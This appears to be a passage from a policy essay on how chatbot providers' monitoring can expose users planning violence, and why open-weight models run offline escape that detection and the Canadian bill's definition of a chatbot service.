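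Mother Jones reports that more than 9 million people used ChatGPT through business plans, under which OpenAI seldom looks at what they write. Businesses have good reasons to demand this privacy, since their staff handle trade secrets and customers' data. But a threat assessment specialist who had seen about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots said most concerned possible violence at corporate workplaces.

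Chatbots may also replace people who would have noticed something. Strangers can see and report a threat on social media, but usually only the company can see one typed into a chatbot. If a lonely person confides in ChatGPT instead of a brother or a classmate, *p* falls. If it fell from 25% to 15%, the provider would need a *c* of about 12% to restore the original risk of detection. The risk could also rise, because some people may tell a chatbot things they would never have told anyone, creating evidence that only the provider would have.

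### Models that nobody watches

None of this applies to an open-weight model that someone runs on a private computer. Its developer does not see the conversations, so *c* is zero. The developer also cannot close the user's account or, after finding a flaw, force the user to install a safer version. The model may still refuse, but nobody but the user learns that it did. The Canadian bill defines a chatbot service as, among other things, an AI system that communicates over the internet and is available through a public website or application, so a model running offline would fall outside that definition.

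Monitoring hosted services could therefore push the most careful plotters towards open-weight models, leaving companies to catch the careless ones. Careless plotters are also the most likely to give themselves away to relatives or the police, so some of the plots that companies expose would have been discovered anyway. But careless people can still kill, and the Tumbler Ridge shooter returned to ChatGPT even after OpenAI had banned her.

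Monitoring of hosted models gives more protection against a difficult attack the further open-weight models lag behind them. Someone planning a simple shooting gains little from the most capable model, but someone who wants AI agents to do the work of a team of scientists may need it, and would have to use it for months, which gives the provider many chances to notice. If open-weight models can do the same work a year later, those chances end after that year. The plotter could then work with no accomplice and no company watching, and the police would have to rely on whatever the project still required outside the computer, such as supplies, premises and laboratory work.
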